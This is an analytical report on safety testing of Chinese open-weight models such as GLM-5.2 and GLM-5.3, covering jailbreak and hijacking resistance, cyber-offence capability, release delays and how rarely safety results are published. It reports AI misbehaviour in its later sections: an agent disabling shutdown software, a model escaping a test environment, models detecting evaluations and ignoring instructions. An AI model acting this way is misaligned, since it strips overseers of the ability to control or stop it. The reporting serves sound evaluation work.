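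Known attacks are the easiest to train against, so CAISI also used software to search for new ones tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the US closed models. This harder test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering the attack text, and CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

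These results are much better than those in CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek. In that evaluation, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when the tester used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models. Agents built on it were, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on US models to follow malicious instructions.

The two evaluations used different requests and attacks, so their percentages don't show a trend. The comparison within the 2026 report is more reliable because it uses the same tests for GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. GLM-5.2 did best of the three at resisting hijacking and at withholding sensitive biology information. This is evidence of progress at Z.ai, but weaker evidence about Chinese developers in general.

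Z.ai itself published no results on cyber capabilities, agent security or safeguards, CAISI notes, so there are no company figures to set against these.

### Why a downloaded copy differs from Z.ai's service

CAISI didn't test the version of GLM-5.2 that Z.ai runs on its own servers, and warns that results for that version might differ, especially for security and safeguards.

A model's host can add filters, and in DeepSeek's test of R1, filters stopped most jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 may also behave quite differently behind Z.ai's filters, but neither CAISI's figures nor DeepSeek's can show by how much.

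A host can also watch for misuse over time. Axios points out that OpenAI would probably detect and ban an attacker who used ChatGPT, whereas nobody sees what a person does with a copy of GLM-5.2 at home. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of research on AI risks, lists better monitoring of outputs among the past year's advances. Such monitoring helps only if the model's operator wants to do it.

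GLM-5.2's refusal training is stored in its parameters, which anyone who downloads the model can change. CAISI tested only what people can obtain by prompting, so it treats its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. GLM-5.2's resistance to jailbreaks therefore protects best against casual misuse and much less against a group with skilled engineers.

Z.ai also can't repair the copies that people already have. A flaw in llama.cpp endangers the server's owner, who therefore has good reason to install the patch, but someone who uses GLM-5.2 for crime has reason to keep the old version. Even if a regulator decided that a missing refusal was a vulnerability, the duty under the 2021 rules to help users upgrade would achieve little.

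Closed models can be jailbroken too. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google may not be able to stop every variant, but they can change their services for all users at once.

Some of the same properties help defenders. A hospital can run GLM-5.2 without sending patient records to another company, and Hugging Face used the model to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can. Hugging Face has engineers who could deploy a new model in an emergency, so its success supports Delangue's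 argument for similar organisations but doesn't answer Papadatos's point about hospitals.

Other companies now offer filters that operators can add. The French developer Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. Like Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, it helps a school or a bank that wants a safe chatbot, but an attacker will run the model without it.

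### The dispute over the testers

At the press conference on 1 September 2026, the CAC's Wang Lihong accused some countries of producing misleading test reports. It is unclear whether Wang meant CAISI, which had published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July (CAISI, 2026), because the Global Times account names no country, tester or report. In the same passage, Wang also complained about export controls.

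The suspicion has some basis. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which also administers US controls on AI chip exports to China. Its reports classify models as American or Chinese, and a poor result for a Chinese model suits US policy and companies. Anthropic has a more direct interest because it competes with Z.ai. It published its own critical test of GLM-5.3 in September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

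CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, however, doesn't look like an attempt to discredit the model. CAISI calls it probably the best open-weight model of its time, reports that it resisted every public hijacking attack, and notes that Z.ai's service might give different results. CAISI also used the prompt that raised the model's mathematics scores, although it could easily have gotten a worse result.

A better criticism of CAISI's safeguard tests is that all the US models it lists are closed and have their filters on, while all the Chinese models are open-weight and have none. The comparison is fair for a buyer choosing between an American service and a self-hosted Chinese model. But it can't show whether American or Chinese developers train their models to refuse more reliably, because any difference in the results could come from the filters. CAISI could have separated the effects of training and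 filters by adding an American open-weight model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, or by repeating the safeguard tests on the unfiltered versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that it used to measure capability.

Others can check only some of the results:

| Result for GLM-5.2 | Can an outsider repeat the test? |
|---|---|
| Scores on ExploitBench, CTF-Archive, science and mathematics | Yes; the tests and the model are public |
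| No refusals on ten ExploitBench tasks | Largely; the benchmark is public |
| Score on PortBench | No; the test is private |
| Resistance to hijacking | No; CAISI's test cases are private |
| Refusals of malicious cyber requests | No; the 30 requests are private |
| Answers to sensitive biology questions | No; the questions are private |

CAISI has good reasons to keep some of this secret. Developers could train on published questions, and a list of the most sensitive biology questions might itself be dangerous. Outsiders can check most of the capability scores, but the secrecy means they have to trust CAISI on most of the safeguard results, which a Chinese official would be most likely to dispute. CAISI could reduce this problem by letting a research institute in a third country run the private tests.

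The finding of no refusals is better supported, because SaferAI got a similar result with its own tasks. Anyone can also download the same model and check. Customers of a closed service can't be sure they are checking the same system, because the company may have changed the model or its filters since the test.

#### Chinese and neutral tests

Chinese researchers test for some of the same dangers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, covers cyber offence, manipulation and strategic deception. It appeared four months before GLM-5.2, so it can't be used to check CAISI's figures. It does show that researchers in China are also concerned about models that can hack, and Wang told the same press conference that models' ability to find vulnerabilities had overturned the traditional logic of cyber defence.

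In a safety report published in January, Ma et al. (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and other American and Chinese models, and found all of them highly vulnerable under adversarial testing. This partly supports Chinese doubts about a simple contrast between safe American and unsafe Chinese models, though the report predates GLM-5.2.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards only on hacking and biology. China's own standard for public chatbots concentrates on other harms, so GLM-5.2 could do well on a test under that standard without contradicting CAISI's findings. Graham Webster of Stanford University makes the related point in The Next Web that China's rules aim more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic misuse.

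Taiwan's National Security Bureau, an intelligence agency, inspected five Chinese chatbot apps in 2025 (DeepSeek, Doubao, Yiyan, Tongyi and Yuanbao) and warned of excessive data collection and biased answers. The bureau has a strong political interest and examined apps instead of downloaded models, so its findings can't establish anything about GLM-5.2.

Tests that evaluators in both China and the United States can run would be more useful than another verdict from either side. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) combines tests for the dangers listed in the EU's code of practice for AI, including help with weapons and cyberattacks, and grades models on them. One test uses legitimate security questions that a model ought to answer, and CAISI's report has no equivalent. If evaluators in both countries ran these tests on GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss, both without filters,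 they could see how much of the gap in CAISI's results remains when two open-weight models are compared.

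## The delayed release of GLM-5.3

On Friday 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, and said it would wait two weeks before releasing the model's weights for public download. It warned that the model had become very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai wanted the time to test and strengthen safety and security controls. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2's weights three days after the first customers got access to the model.

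During the two weeks, selected security partners could use GLM-5.3 in controlled environments. Accounts differ on whether anyone else could. A WIRED article republished by ChinaTechNews, *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), describes a limited release to trusted partners. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* says the model was available from the start through Z.ai's coding products and its API, which lets other companies' software call the model. The second account is probably right, because *GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis by noze, an IT company that builds security tools, explained on 18 August which settings API customers could use. The partners may have had fewer restrictions than ordinary customers.

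Z.ai published the weights before the end of August.

### How much the model had improved

GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every gain to more post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and the developer rewards success. In the model card published with the weights, Z.ai says that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected". Axios reports that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model on cyber tasks, so the surprise can only have been how quickly it improved.

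These are Z.ai's own measurements:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: triggering known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: building attacks on known browser flaws | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym: attacks built within two hours, out of 869 | 29 | 105 | 181 | 216 |

News reports focused on CyberGym, where GLM-5.3 outscored the US models. Its lead over Fable 5 is about ten tasks out of 1,507 in a single run, which chance could easily produce. As noze points out, CyberGym also tests whether a model can write an input that triggers a known bug, not whether it can discover one. The test has four levels, which differ in how much the model is told about the bug beforehand, and an older model's score rose from about 3% at the lowest level to about 17% at the highest. Z.ai does not state in its notes which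 level it used.

The results on building attacks are more important, and outside evaluators have partly confirmed them. CAISI had measured 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, close to Z.ai's figure. On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation that found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

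### What Z.ai did in the two weeks

Ding and Anderson write in a Bloomberg story of 17 November that Z.ai carried out security reviews and alerted organisations to vulnerabilities before releasing the weights. Z.ai has not publicly said which tests it ran, what the results were or whether it changed the model as a result.

The *GLM-5.3* card gives results on 16 benchmarks, all of which measure ability rather than refusals or resistance to jailbreaks. Its cyber scores are identical to those Z.ai announced on 14 August, so either the extra work didn't affect them or Z.ai didn't repeat the tests. Z.ai may also have strengthened only its hosted service, by adding filters that a downloaded copy lacks.

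Tests of the released model suggest that its safeguards are weak. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the AI security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen multi-stage simulated attacks. The model completed three at least once and refused none of the offensive tasks. In separate tests, it repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular told it not to. Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in most of their simulated tests.

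No outsider published a safeguard test of the 14 August version, so these results don't rule out that Z.ai made changes. Z.ai could settle the question by running the same malicious requests on both versions and publishing the two refusal rates.

### The 2,436 reported flaws

Along with the model, Z.ai announced that its GLM models had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, and it opened a public ledger to track them. On 18 August, noze read these figures there:

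| Entry in the ledger | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings | 2,436 |
| Publicly disclosed | 53 |
| Still under embargo | 2,383 |
| Submitted by the security company Clouditera | 1,364 |
| Submitted by a laboratory at Tsinghua University | 325 |
| Submitted by a laboratory at Nankai University | 212 |
| Submitted by NSFOCUS | 205 |

According to My Big Plunge, experts reviewed and screened the findings and removed duplicates before Z.ai counted them. Such checking can take a lot of human work. The CyberGym paper describes a search for new flaws in which an AI system caused 759 crashes, and people who checked them by hand confirmed nine previously unknown flaws. At that rate, Z.ai's partners would have had to examine about 205,000 crashes to confirm 2,436 flaws, though they may well have had a better tool. noze says the figures describe a disclosure programme rather than a model. They can't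 show how many of the flaws GLM found without help.

Outsiders can examine the 53 disclosed findings, about 2% of the total. For the rest, they have to trust Z.ai and the teams that submitted them. All of those teams gain from a large number of discoveries, and several sell security products.

Sources also disagree about severity. noze and Axios describe the 1,097 most serious flaws as critical or high. My Big Plunge and SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* call the same 1,097 "medium-to-high". If the group includes medium flaws, the number of highly dangerous ones could be far lower.

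#### Who learned of the flaws

Z.ai said it was notifying the affected projects. Axios names the Linux kernel and widely used VMware and Apache projects among them. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) adds Android, Windows and macOS, although other accounts describe all 269 projects as open source, which Windows is not. No public list shows which maintainers received a report and when.

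The number of repaired flaws is also unknown. Counting the ledger's "disclosed" entries would not give that number, because a maintainer may have fixed a flaw that is still under embargo, and a finder may publish an unfixed one.

It is also unclear how many reports went to Chinese authorities. The 2021 rules require Z.ai and its partners to report a flaw only if it is in a component they build into their own products. However, Chinese maintainers must report flaws in their projects, and any partner that belongs to the CNNVD must submit flaws to it. With so many projects and Chinese security companies involved, some of the reports very probably reached the state, possibly before a patch existed, though no public record confirms this.

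### 360's claim and other discoveries

The security company 360 had made a similar claim in the spring, around the time Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It said its system of cooperating AI agents had found nearly 1,000 vulnerabilities, more than 50 of them high-severity, in products including Windows, Microsoft Office, Android and OpenClaw. 360 also won the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest, and credited the system with about half the flaws it found there.

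Eugenio Benincasa of ETH Zurich analysed these claims on the blog Natto Thoughts. According to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm's AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos*, he concluded that 360's system seems significant but does not yet match the reasoning described for Mythos. He compares it to Google's Big Sleep, which speeds up separate stages of a researcher's work but does not run the whole search by itself.

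Two of 360's examples are specific enough to look up. One is a critical Office flaw that 360 says had gone unnoticed for about eight years before its agent found it within minutes. The other is a Windows kernel flaw whose discovery Microsoft credits to researchers from Taiwan and South Korea. According to SecurityWeek, this casts doubt on 360's claim. But two teams can find the same flaw independently, so the credit doesn't prove that 360 made the discovery up.

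The totals from 360 and Z.ai can't be used to rank their systems. By 360's own count, about 5% of the flaws it reported were high-severity, compared with 45% in Z.ai's top group. Different targets and grading could explain much of that gap.

In November, a report credited Chinese models with finding 63 weaknesses in proposed Chinese encryption standards. Flaws in a proposed standard are easier to deal with because the drafters can correct them before anyone builds products on it. The total doesn't show how many of the weaknesses would have let someone break the encryption.

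### Later models with less offensive ability

By mid-November, other large Chinese developers had gone further than a delay. Ding and Anderson report three decisions:

- **Alibaba** unveiled the newest version of its flagship Qwen model without its weights, so customers can't download the full model or alter it.
- **Tencent** reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November.
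- **Moonshot** took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. An earlier model, Kimi K3, had broken out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute.

Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said at an event in Hong Kong that models' cyber ability would reach a point "where it's actually possible to do harm". Hackers were already using open Chinese models. The US security company CrowdStrike reported in October that attackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

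A developer can reduce a model's offensive ability by leaving material about attacks out of the training data. This is harder to undo in a downloaded copy than refusal training, because restoring a missing skill takes suitable data and more computing power. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that the approach balances cost and effectiveness well but can't eliminate the risk.

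One reason for caution is that Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.3's score on building attacks without replacing the base model, so a well-funded group might restore a similar skill in Hy4 or Kimi K3.1 Pro the same way. Few criminals could afford Z.ai's training methods, but a government could. The new models may also be less useful to defenders, although the developers say they improved defensive skills at the same time. Checking this would require scores for both attack and defensive skills in the new models and their predecessors, which Ding and Anderson do not give.

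### The draft export ban

On 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of export controls, 23 of them in AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts 14 bans and 26 restrictions that would require exporters to get a licence. The public could comment until 15 November, but exporters had to start registering transfers of these technologies immediately under a temporary system. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the list that came with such a system, and thinks the government wants the data before it decides what to license.

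Accounts of the bans differ in emphasis. Ding and Anderson describe a ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) mentions bans on models trained on key sensitive national data, and on agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence and core government work. The first description could cover a general-purpose model that is good at hacking, while the second mainly covers systems built for the Chinese state.

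According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the planned restrictions would cover models trained on "important data" with at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage and safety. GLM-5.3 has about 753 billion parameters, well below the size threshold, but a successor might qualify through its ranking.

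Open-source technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and other open-source exports could receive licences automatically, so the ministries don't seem to want to end open releases. But a new model isn't in the public domain until its developer publishes it, and ChinaTalk notes that it is unclear what counts as exporting an AI model. Depending on the definition, a company in Beijing might have to register before it uploads weights to Hugging Face.

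A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the controls would prevent misuse and keep AI "under human control", and warned of attacks on infrastructure by non-state actors. Analysts quoted by Global Times described updates to the list as routine and necessary to stop core technology from leaving the country.

### Safety, sales and state control

Z.ai can't have delayed GLM-5.3 to comply with the export proposal, which appeared two months later. Its stated safety reason is believable, since later tests confirmed the ability it had warned about and the company did alert organisations. But the delay also suited its business. For two weeks, anyone who wanted to use GLM-5.3 had to get it from Z.ai. The company launched OpenVuln, a service that scans code with the model, and offered scans to the maintainers of open-source projects. Warning that the model was dangerously good at hacking also advertised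 it to security customers. If safety had been its only concern, Z.ai would have had good reason to publish its test results as well.

Alibaba may have kept the weights private more for commercial reasons than to prevent misuse. Private weights prevent misuse of downloaded copies, but they also prevent other companies from hosting the model and undercutting Alibaba's price. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers had given up revenue by releasing models openly, in return for trust and worldwide use. A company that already has the users has less reason to give up that revenue.

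Tencent and Moonshot gave up an ability that some customers would pay for, so immediate sales are a weaker explanation in their case. They may have feared misuse, or expected a less dangerous model to pass the new controls more easily. The timing is consistent with either reason, and both could be true.

State control is clearest in the export draft. Charles Li of TeamT5, which tracks hacking in the Asia-Pacific region, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly views cyber ability as a strategic asset. ChinaTalk describes the export list as a set of technologies that give China leverage over other countries. The ministry may still be sincerely concerned about attacks, because a hacker abroad could use a Chinese model to attack Chinese networks. But an export rule does nothing about misuse inside China, so preventing misuse can't be its only purpose.

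### What a two-week delay can achieve

A delay gives maintainers time to fix flaws a model has found before attackers can use the same model to look for them. In September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks, so attackers could not have downloaded an equally capable one in August.

Two weeks was short for this purpose. On 18 August, ten days before the planned release, 2,383 findings were still under embargo, an average of about nine per project. In the Whisper Leak case, large companies with paid security staff took about two months or longer to fix a single flaw. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and after they release a patch, their users still have to install it. Once the weights were public, anyone with enough computing power could run GLM-5.3 on the same projects and might find flaws that Z.ai was still keeping secret.

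Z.ai acknowledged that it can't control how people use or modify the model after release. Hugging Face later showed 410,074 downloads in a month, though that count can include repeated and automated downloads. It also listed 37 compressed versions of the model and three that other people had trained further.

A longer delay would also have had drawbacks. Defenders who can't send their code to an outside company would have waited longer for a model they could run themselves, and rival developers would have had time to catch up. Z.ai could have tied the release to repairs instead of a set date, for example by waiting until maintainers had fixed 90% of the most serious flaws. It would then have needed a final deadline so that a few unresponsive projects couldn't hold up the release forever.

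## How many Chinese model releases come with published safety tests

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 with 16 ability scores and no results on refusals or jailbreaks. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a Californian firm that sells research on chips and AI, reported how common such omissions are in China. It reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 and looked for safety results that an outsider could match to a particular model. These are its figures, as Reuters reported them in The Indian Express:

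| | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety result tied to the model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The models came from nine companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. Another 13 releases are in neither the 31 nor the 813, presumably because they came with a safety statement too general to count.

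For 22 of the 31 releases, the results appeared only after launch. A late result can still help someone choosing a hosted chatbot, but it is less useful to people who downloaded an open-weight model in its first week and built a product on it.

### What counts as a disclosure

SemiAnalysis counted a safety result only if it gave a number or a substantive conclusion about a named model. For example, "The model refused 480 of 500 harmful requests" would count, but "we trained the model to be safe" would not. The result could concern harmful output, toxicity, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. According to the Arabic news site Arab48, the researchers searched model cards (descriptions that developers publish with a model), launch notes and technical reports.

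DeepSeek, for example, states in a public document that it runs safety evaluations and attack tests. This statement doesn't meet the definition because it doesn't include results for any model. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 probably don't meet it either, because they come from an outside evaluator and not from Z.ai's own documents.

The bar is low in other ways, since a single toxicity score is enough even if the developer never tried a jailbreak. SemiAnalysis also looked for more demanding evidence: published tests of dangerous capabilities in cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. It found no major Chinese developer that had released a frontier text model (one of the most capable of its time) with published tests in all three areas.

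Some results are hard to classify. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's scores for building attacks that exploit browser flaws, which readers can take as a warning or an advertisement. It is unclear whether SemiAnalysis counted them as a safety result.

### Every size counts separately

The 857 releases consist of 741 product models and 116 research models. SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's test result to its other sizes and variants, which lowers the share of releases with results. For example, if a company released a model in ten sizes and published a jailbreak test of only the largest, SemiAnalysis would count one release in ten as having a result. Counting by model family would put the company at 100%.

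Counting model families instead of individual releases could change the share considerably. If the average family had five members, the 857 releases would form about 171 families. The share of families with at least one published test result would be 18% if the 31 results came from 31 different families, but only 6% if they came from ten. The 3.6% of releases with published results may therefore differ from the share of major models with them.

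Leaving out the research models would make much less difference. Even if all 31 results belonged to product models, the share would rise only to 4.2%.

I think the strict rule is still right for someone deciding whether to run a particular model. DeepSeek's R1 and V3 share a base model, but in DeepSeek's own test without filters, R1 was far easier to jailbreak. One can infer little from that result about a small distilled version of R1 on a student's laptop. A count by family would be better for judging whether developers publish safety work at all.

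The single figure covers 2021 to 2026, a period that begins almost two years before ChatGPT, when few developers anywhere published tests of this kind. Showing whether Chinese companies have become more open would require a separate share for each year.

### Untested, or tested in private

SemiAnalysis warns that a model may have been tested even if the documents it examined don't report a result. Companies almost certainly tested some of the 813 models, because public chatbots in China must pass a safety assessment before launch. The CAC does not publish the scores from these assessments.

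A company may keep its results private to avoid headlines about a bad score or attempts to disprove a good one. The tests are also immature. CAICT wrote in January 2026 that defences for AI were still at an exploratory stage and that testing was becoming harder. But a hospital that wants to run one of the 813 models can't tell whether the model passed a test, failed one or was never tested.

SemiAnalysis also advises against using the shares to rank companies, because companies name and count model versions differently. A company that publishes a result for its only model scores 100%, while one that publishes results for four of its 20 models scores 20%, despite covering four times as many models. The shares also don't reflect how good the results are, so a developer could raise its share by publishing a very poor one.

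### Three releases with published results

Reuters does not name the 31 releases. DeepSeek's R1 is probably one of them, since the company published its safety tests in September 2025, eight months after the model's release. The results differed widely with and without the filter, and publishing them exposed DeepSeek to criticism. *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, a China Media Project article in Lingua Sinica, points out that DeepSeek's own papers report a jailbreak rate up to three times that of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI.

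The China Media Project also tried jailbreaks in English on DeepSeek's website, where the filter was presumably running, and says it easily obtained instructions for making drugs, poisons and explosives. It gives no success rate, so its result doesn't refute DeepSeek's figure of 4.3% unsafe answers with the filter on. But the result suggests that an attacker who picks a good jailbreak can get unsafe answers much more often than that average.

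Unlike the other examples, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard is a filter, so the accuracy scores in its technical report don't measure how often Alibaba's chatbots produce harmful text. The report covers several sizes and versions of the filter, so it could account for several of the 31 releases if SemiAnalysis included Qwen3Guard.

Huawei is not among the nine companies, so the count excludes its DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a modified version of R1 that it made with Zhejiang University, apparently without DeepSeek's involvement. *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the model blocks nearly 100% of 14 common threats and performs within 1% of the original on several ability tests. But its success rate in defending against jailbreaks such as role-play and coded requests was just over 40%, so more than half of those attacks may still have worked.

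### How American developers compare

SemiAnalysis gives no comparable figure for the United States. Reuters notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports or model cards for some major launches, but this is too vague to convert into a percentage. A fair count would also have to include every small version and research model from American companies, and cover developers that disclose less than these three. Even then, most of the published results would come from the developers themselves. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that much of the testing at leading American companies stays in-house.

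The nearest thing to a comparison comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which a panel of reviewers graded nine developers. The institute campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. These are three of its grades for each company:

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C |
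| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- |
| xAI | F | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, as did the French company Mistral, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did better than Meta and xAI on current harms. According to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*, the previous edition found no public safety framework at any of the three, but also found that binding rules on content labels and incident reports made Chinese companies more accountable than Western ones in some respects.

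Based on the grades, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would probably come out ahead in a count of flagship models with published safety tests. The grades are much weaker evidence of what the result would be if the count included every American release.

### CAICT's tests and certificates

Outside bodies publish some safety test results that the developers don't. CAICT, which belongs to MIIT, tested 15 open coding models in 2025: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu AI and two from DeepSeek. It rated one as a controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high.

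AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, gives the main results. People without expertise who asked for attack code in plain language got working code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of the more advanced prompt attacks. When testers supplied code and asked for a malicious rewrite, the models resisted 53.7% of the time.

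This one round covered about half as many models as the 31 that SemiAnalysis found in almost six years of releases. But ChinAI notes that CAICT has anonymised most of the results it reports. For instance, it says that harmful output from one Chinese reasoning model rose by 200% under attack, but it doesn't name the model, so customers can't avoid it and other researchers can't repeat the test. The severity is also unclear, because a 200% rise could be from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%.

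CAICT's report names DeepSeek's R1 in connection with a flaw that Peking University researchers found. A short, harmless question about the distance between two paths in a tree, or even random characters, could make the model reason without stopping. An attacker could use this to waste a company's computing power.

CAICT invited companies to register for its 2026 round of tests, which it planned for June and July, and promised to issue certificates and publish results afterwards. The tests cover AI smartphones, development platforms and agents that automate security work, as well as coding models. Registration is voluntary, so companies that didn't register can't be identified from a list of certificates, and those that expect a bad result have a reason not to register.

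ChinAI's *Abandoned?* describes how CAICT runs the programme with an industry alliance. CAICT needs companies to keep taking part, which gives it a reason to be discreet about poor results. It also helps set national AI standards and drafted the safety commitments that many of the same companies signed, so it gains influence if its tests become widely accepted. Still, it published unflattering figures about models from three of the country's best-known developers, which suggests the programme is not purely promotional.

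### 360 and other testers

The security company 360 released a report on evaluating large models on 17 September 2026. According to Sina, 360 wants testers to check where a model's data came from, whether a user's prompts can make the model exceed its permissions, and whether the operator can stop and trace abnormal behaviour. It recommends different standards for finance, medicine and government, and new tests whenever the model version, knowledge base, prompts or tools change. The call for new tests supports SemiAnalysis's decision not to apply one version's results to another.

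Sina's account of the report gives no test results for any named Chinese model, but it reports that models from four American developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind) got past isolation measures in tests. The article also promotes 360's Large Model Guard, which tests models before launch and protects them from attacks afterwards. 360 therefore stands to make sales if customers follow its advice.

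Fangcun AI, a safety company in Beijing, has published results from 34 evaluations of an agent built on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. The model did better than earlier V4 systems in several tests, including ones on blackmail. But when warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2%.

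The result was alarming or fairly reassuring depending on one sentence in the prompt, so a published score is hard to interpret without the test instructions. Fangcun says DeepSeek gave it no money, free computing power or special access. Fangcun used the public API, so other researchers could attempt the same tests. As a safety company, it may gain business from public concern, but it reported improvements as well as failures. The model came out in October, too late to be included in SemiAnalysis's count.

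Concordia AI runs a public platform that monitors risks from frontier models. Headlines in its *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, and in August that Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold. Concordia works to promote AI safety, so it too has an interest in people taking these risks seriously.

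### The September 2026 framework

Chinese authorities have also begun to describe models that could defeat safety tests. On 14 September 2026, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released version 3.0 of its AI safety governance framework. It prepared the framework with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

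TC260 warns in the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) that AI is showing signs of improving itself and that the speed and direction of progress could escape human control. The risks it lists include models that obtain permissions or outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive evaluators and hide their abilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, left its test environment during a UK evaluation.

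If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its score will be too favourable, even if the developer publishes everything honestly. Fangcun reported that DeepSeek's model often appeared to detect that it was being evaluated. Testers can look for this by comparing how a model behaves in obvious tests and in realistic tasks, though a capable model may detect that the realistic tasks are also tests.

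According to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary in OhmyNews, the framework also sorts risks into five levels and treats agents somewhat like employees. It advises operators to give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, have a person approve risky actions, and cancel an agent's credentials when it is no longer in use. Several of these measures would have limited the damage in the OpenClaw cases.

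None of this obliges a developer to publish a test. PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun described the framework's measures as recommendations. SemiAnalysis notes that the framework imposes no mandatory duties tied to a model's capability, and that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users. GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at building attacks, but that improvement did not in itself require Z.ai to run or publish any additional test.

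Guo said that China gives equal weight to development and security and continues to improve its laws. The recommendations may also become firmer over time, since OhmyNews describes the framework as leading to national standards, then industry rules, and finally company practice. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, which covers the previous version, presents the yearly updates as the CAC's way of keeping its influence without rushing out new binding law.

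SemiAnalysis's count ends one day after version 3.0 of the framework came out, so it can't show whether the framework has led companies to publish more safety tests. A later count using the same method could show whether it has.
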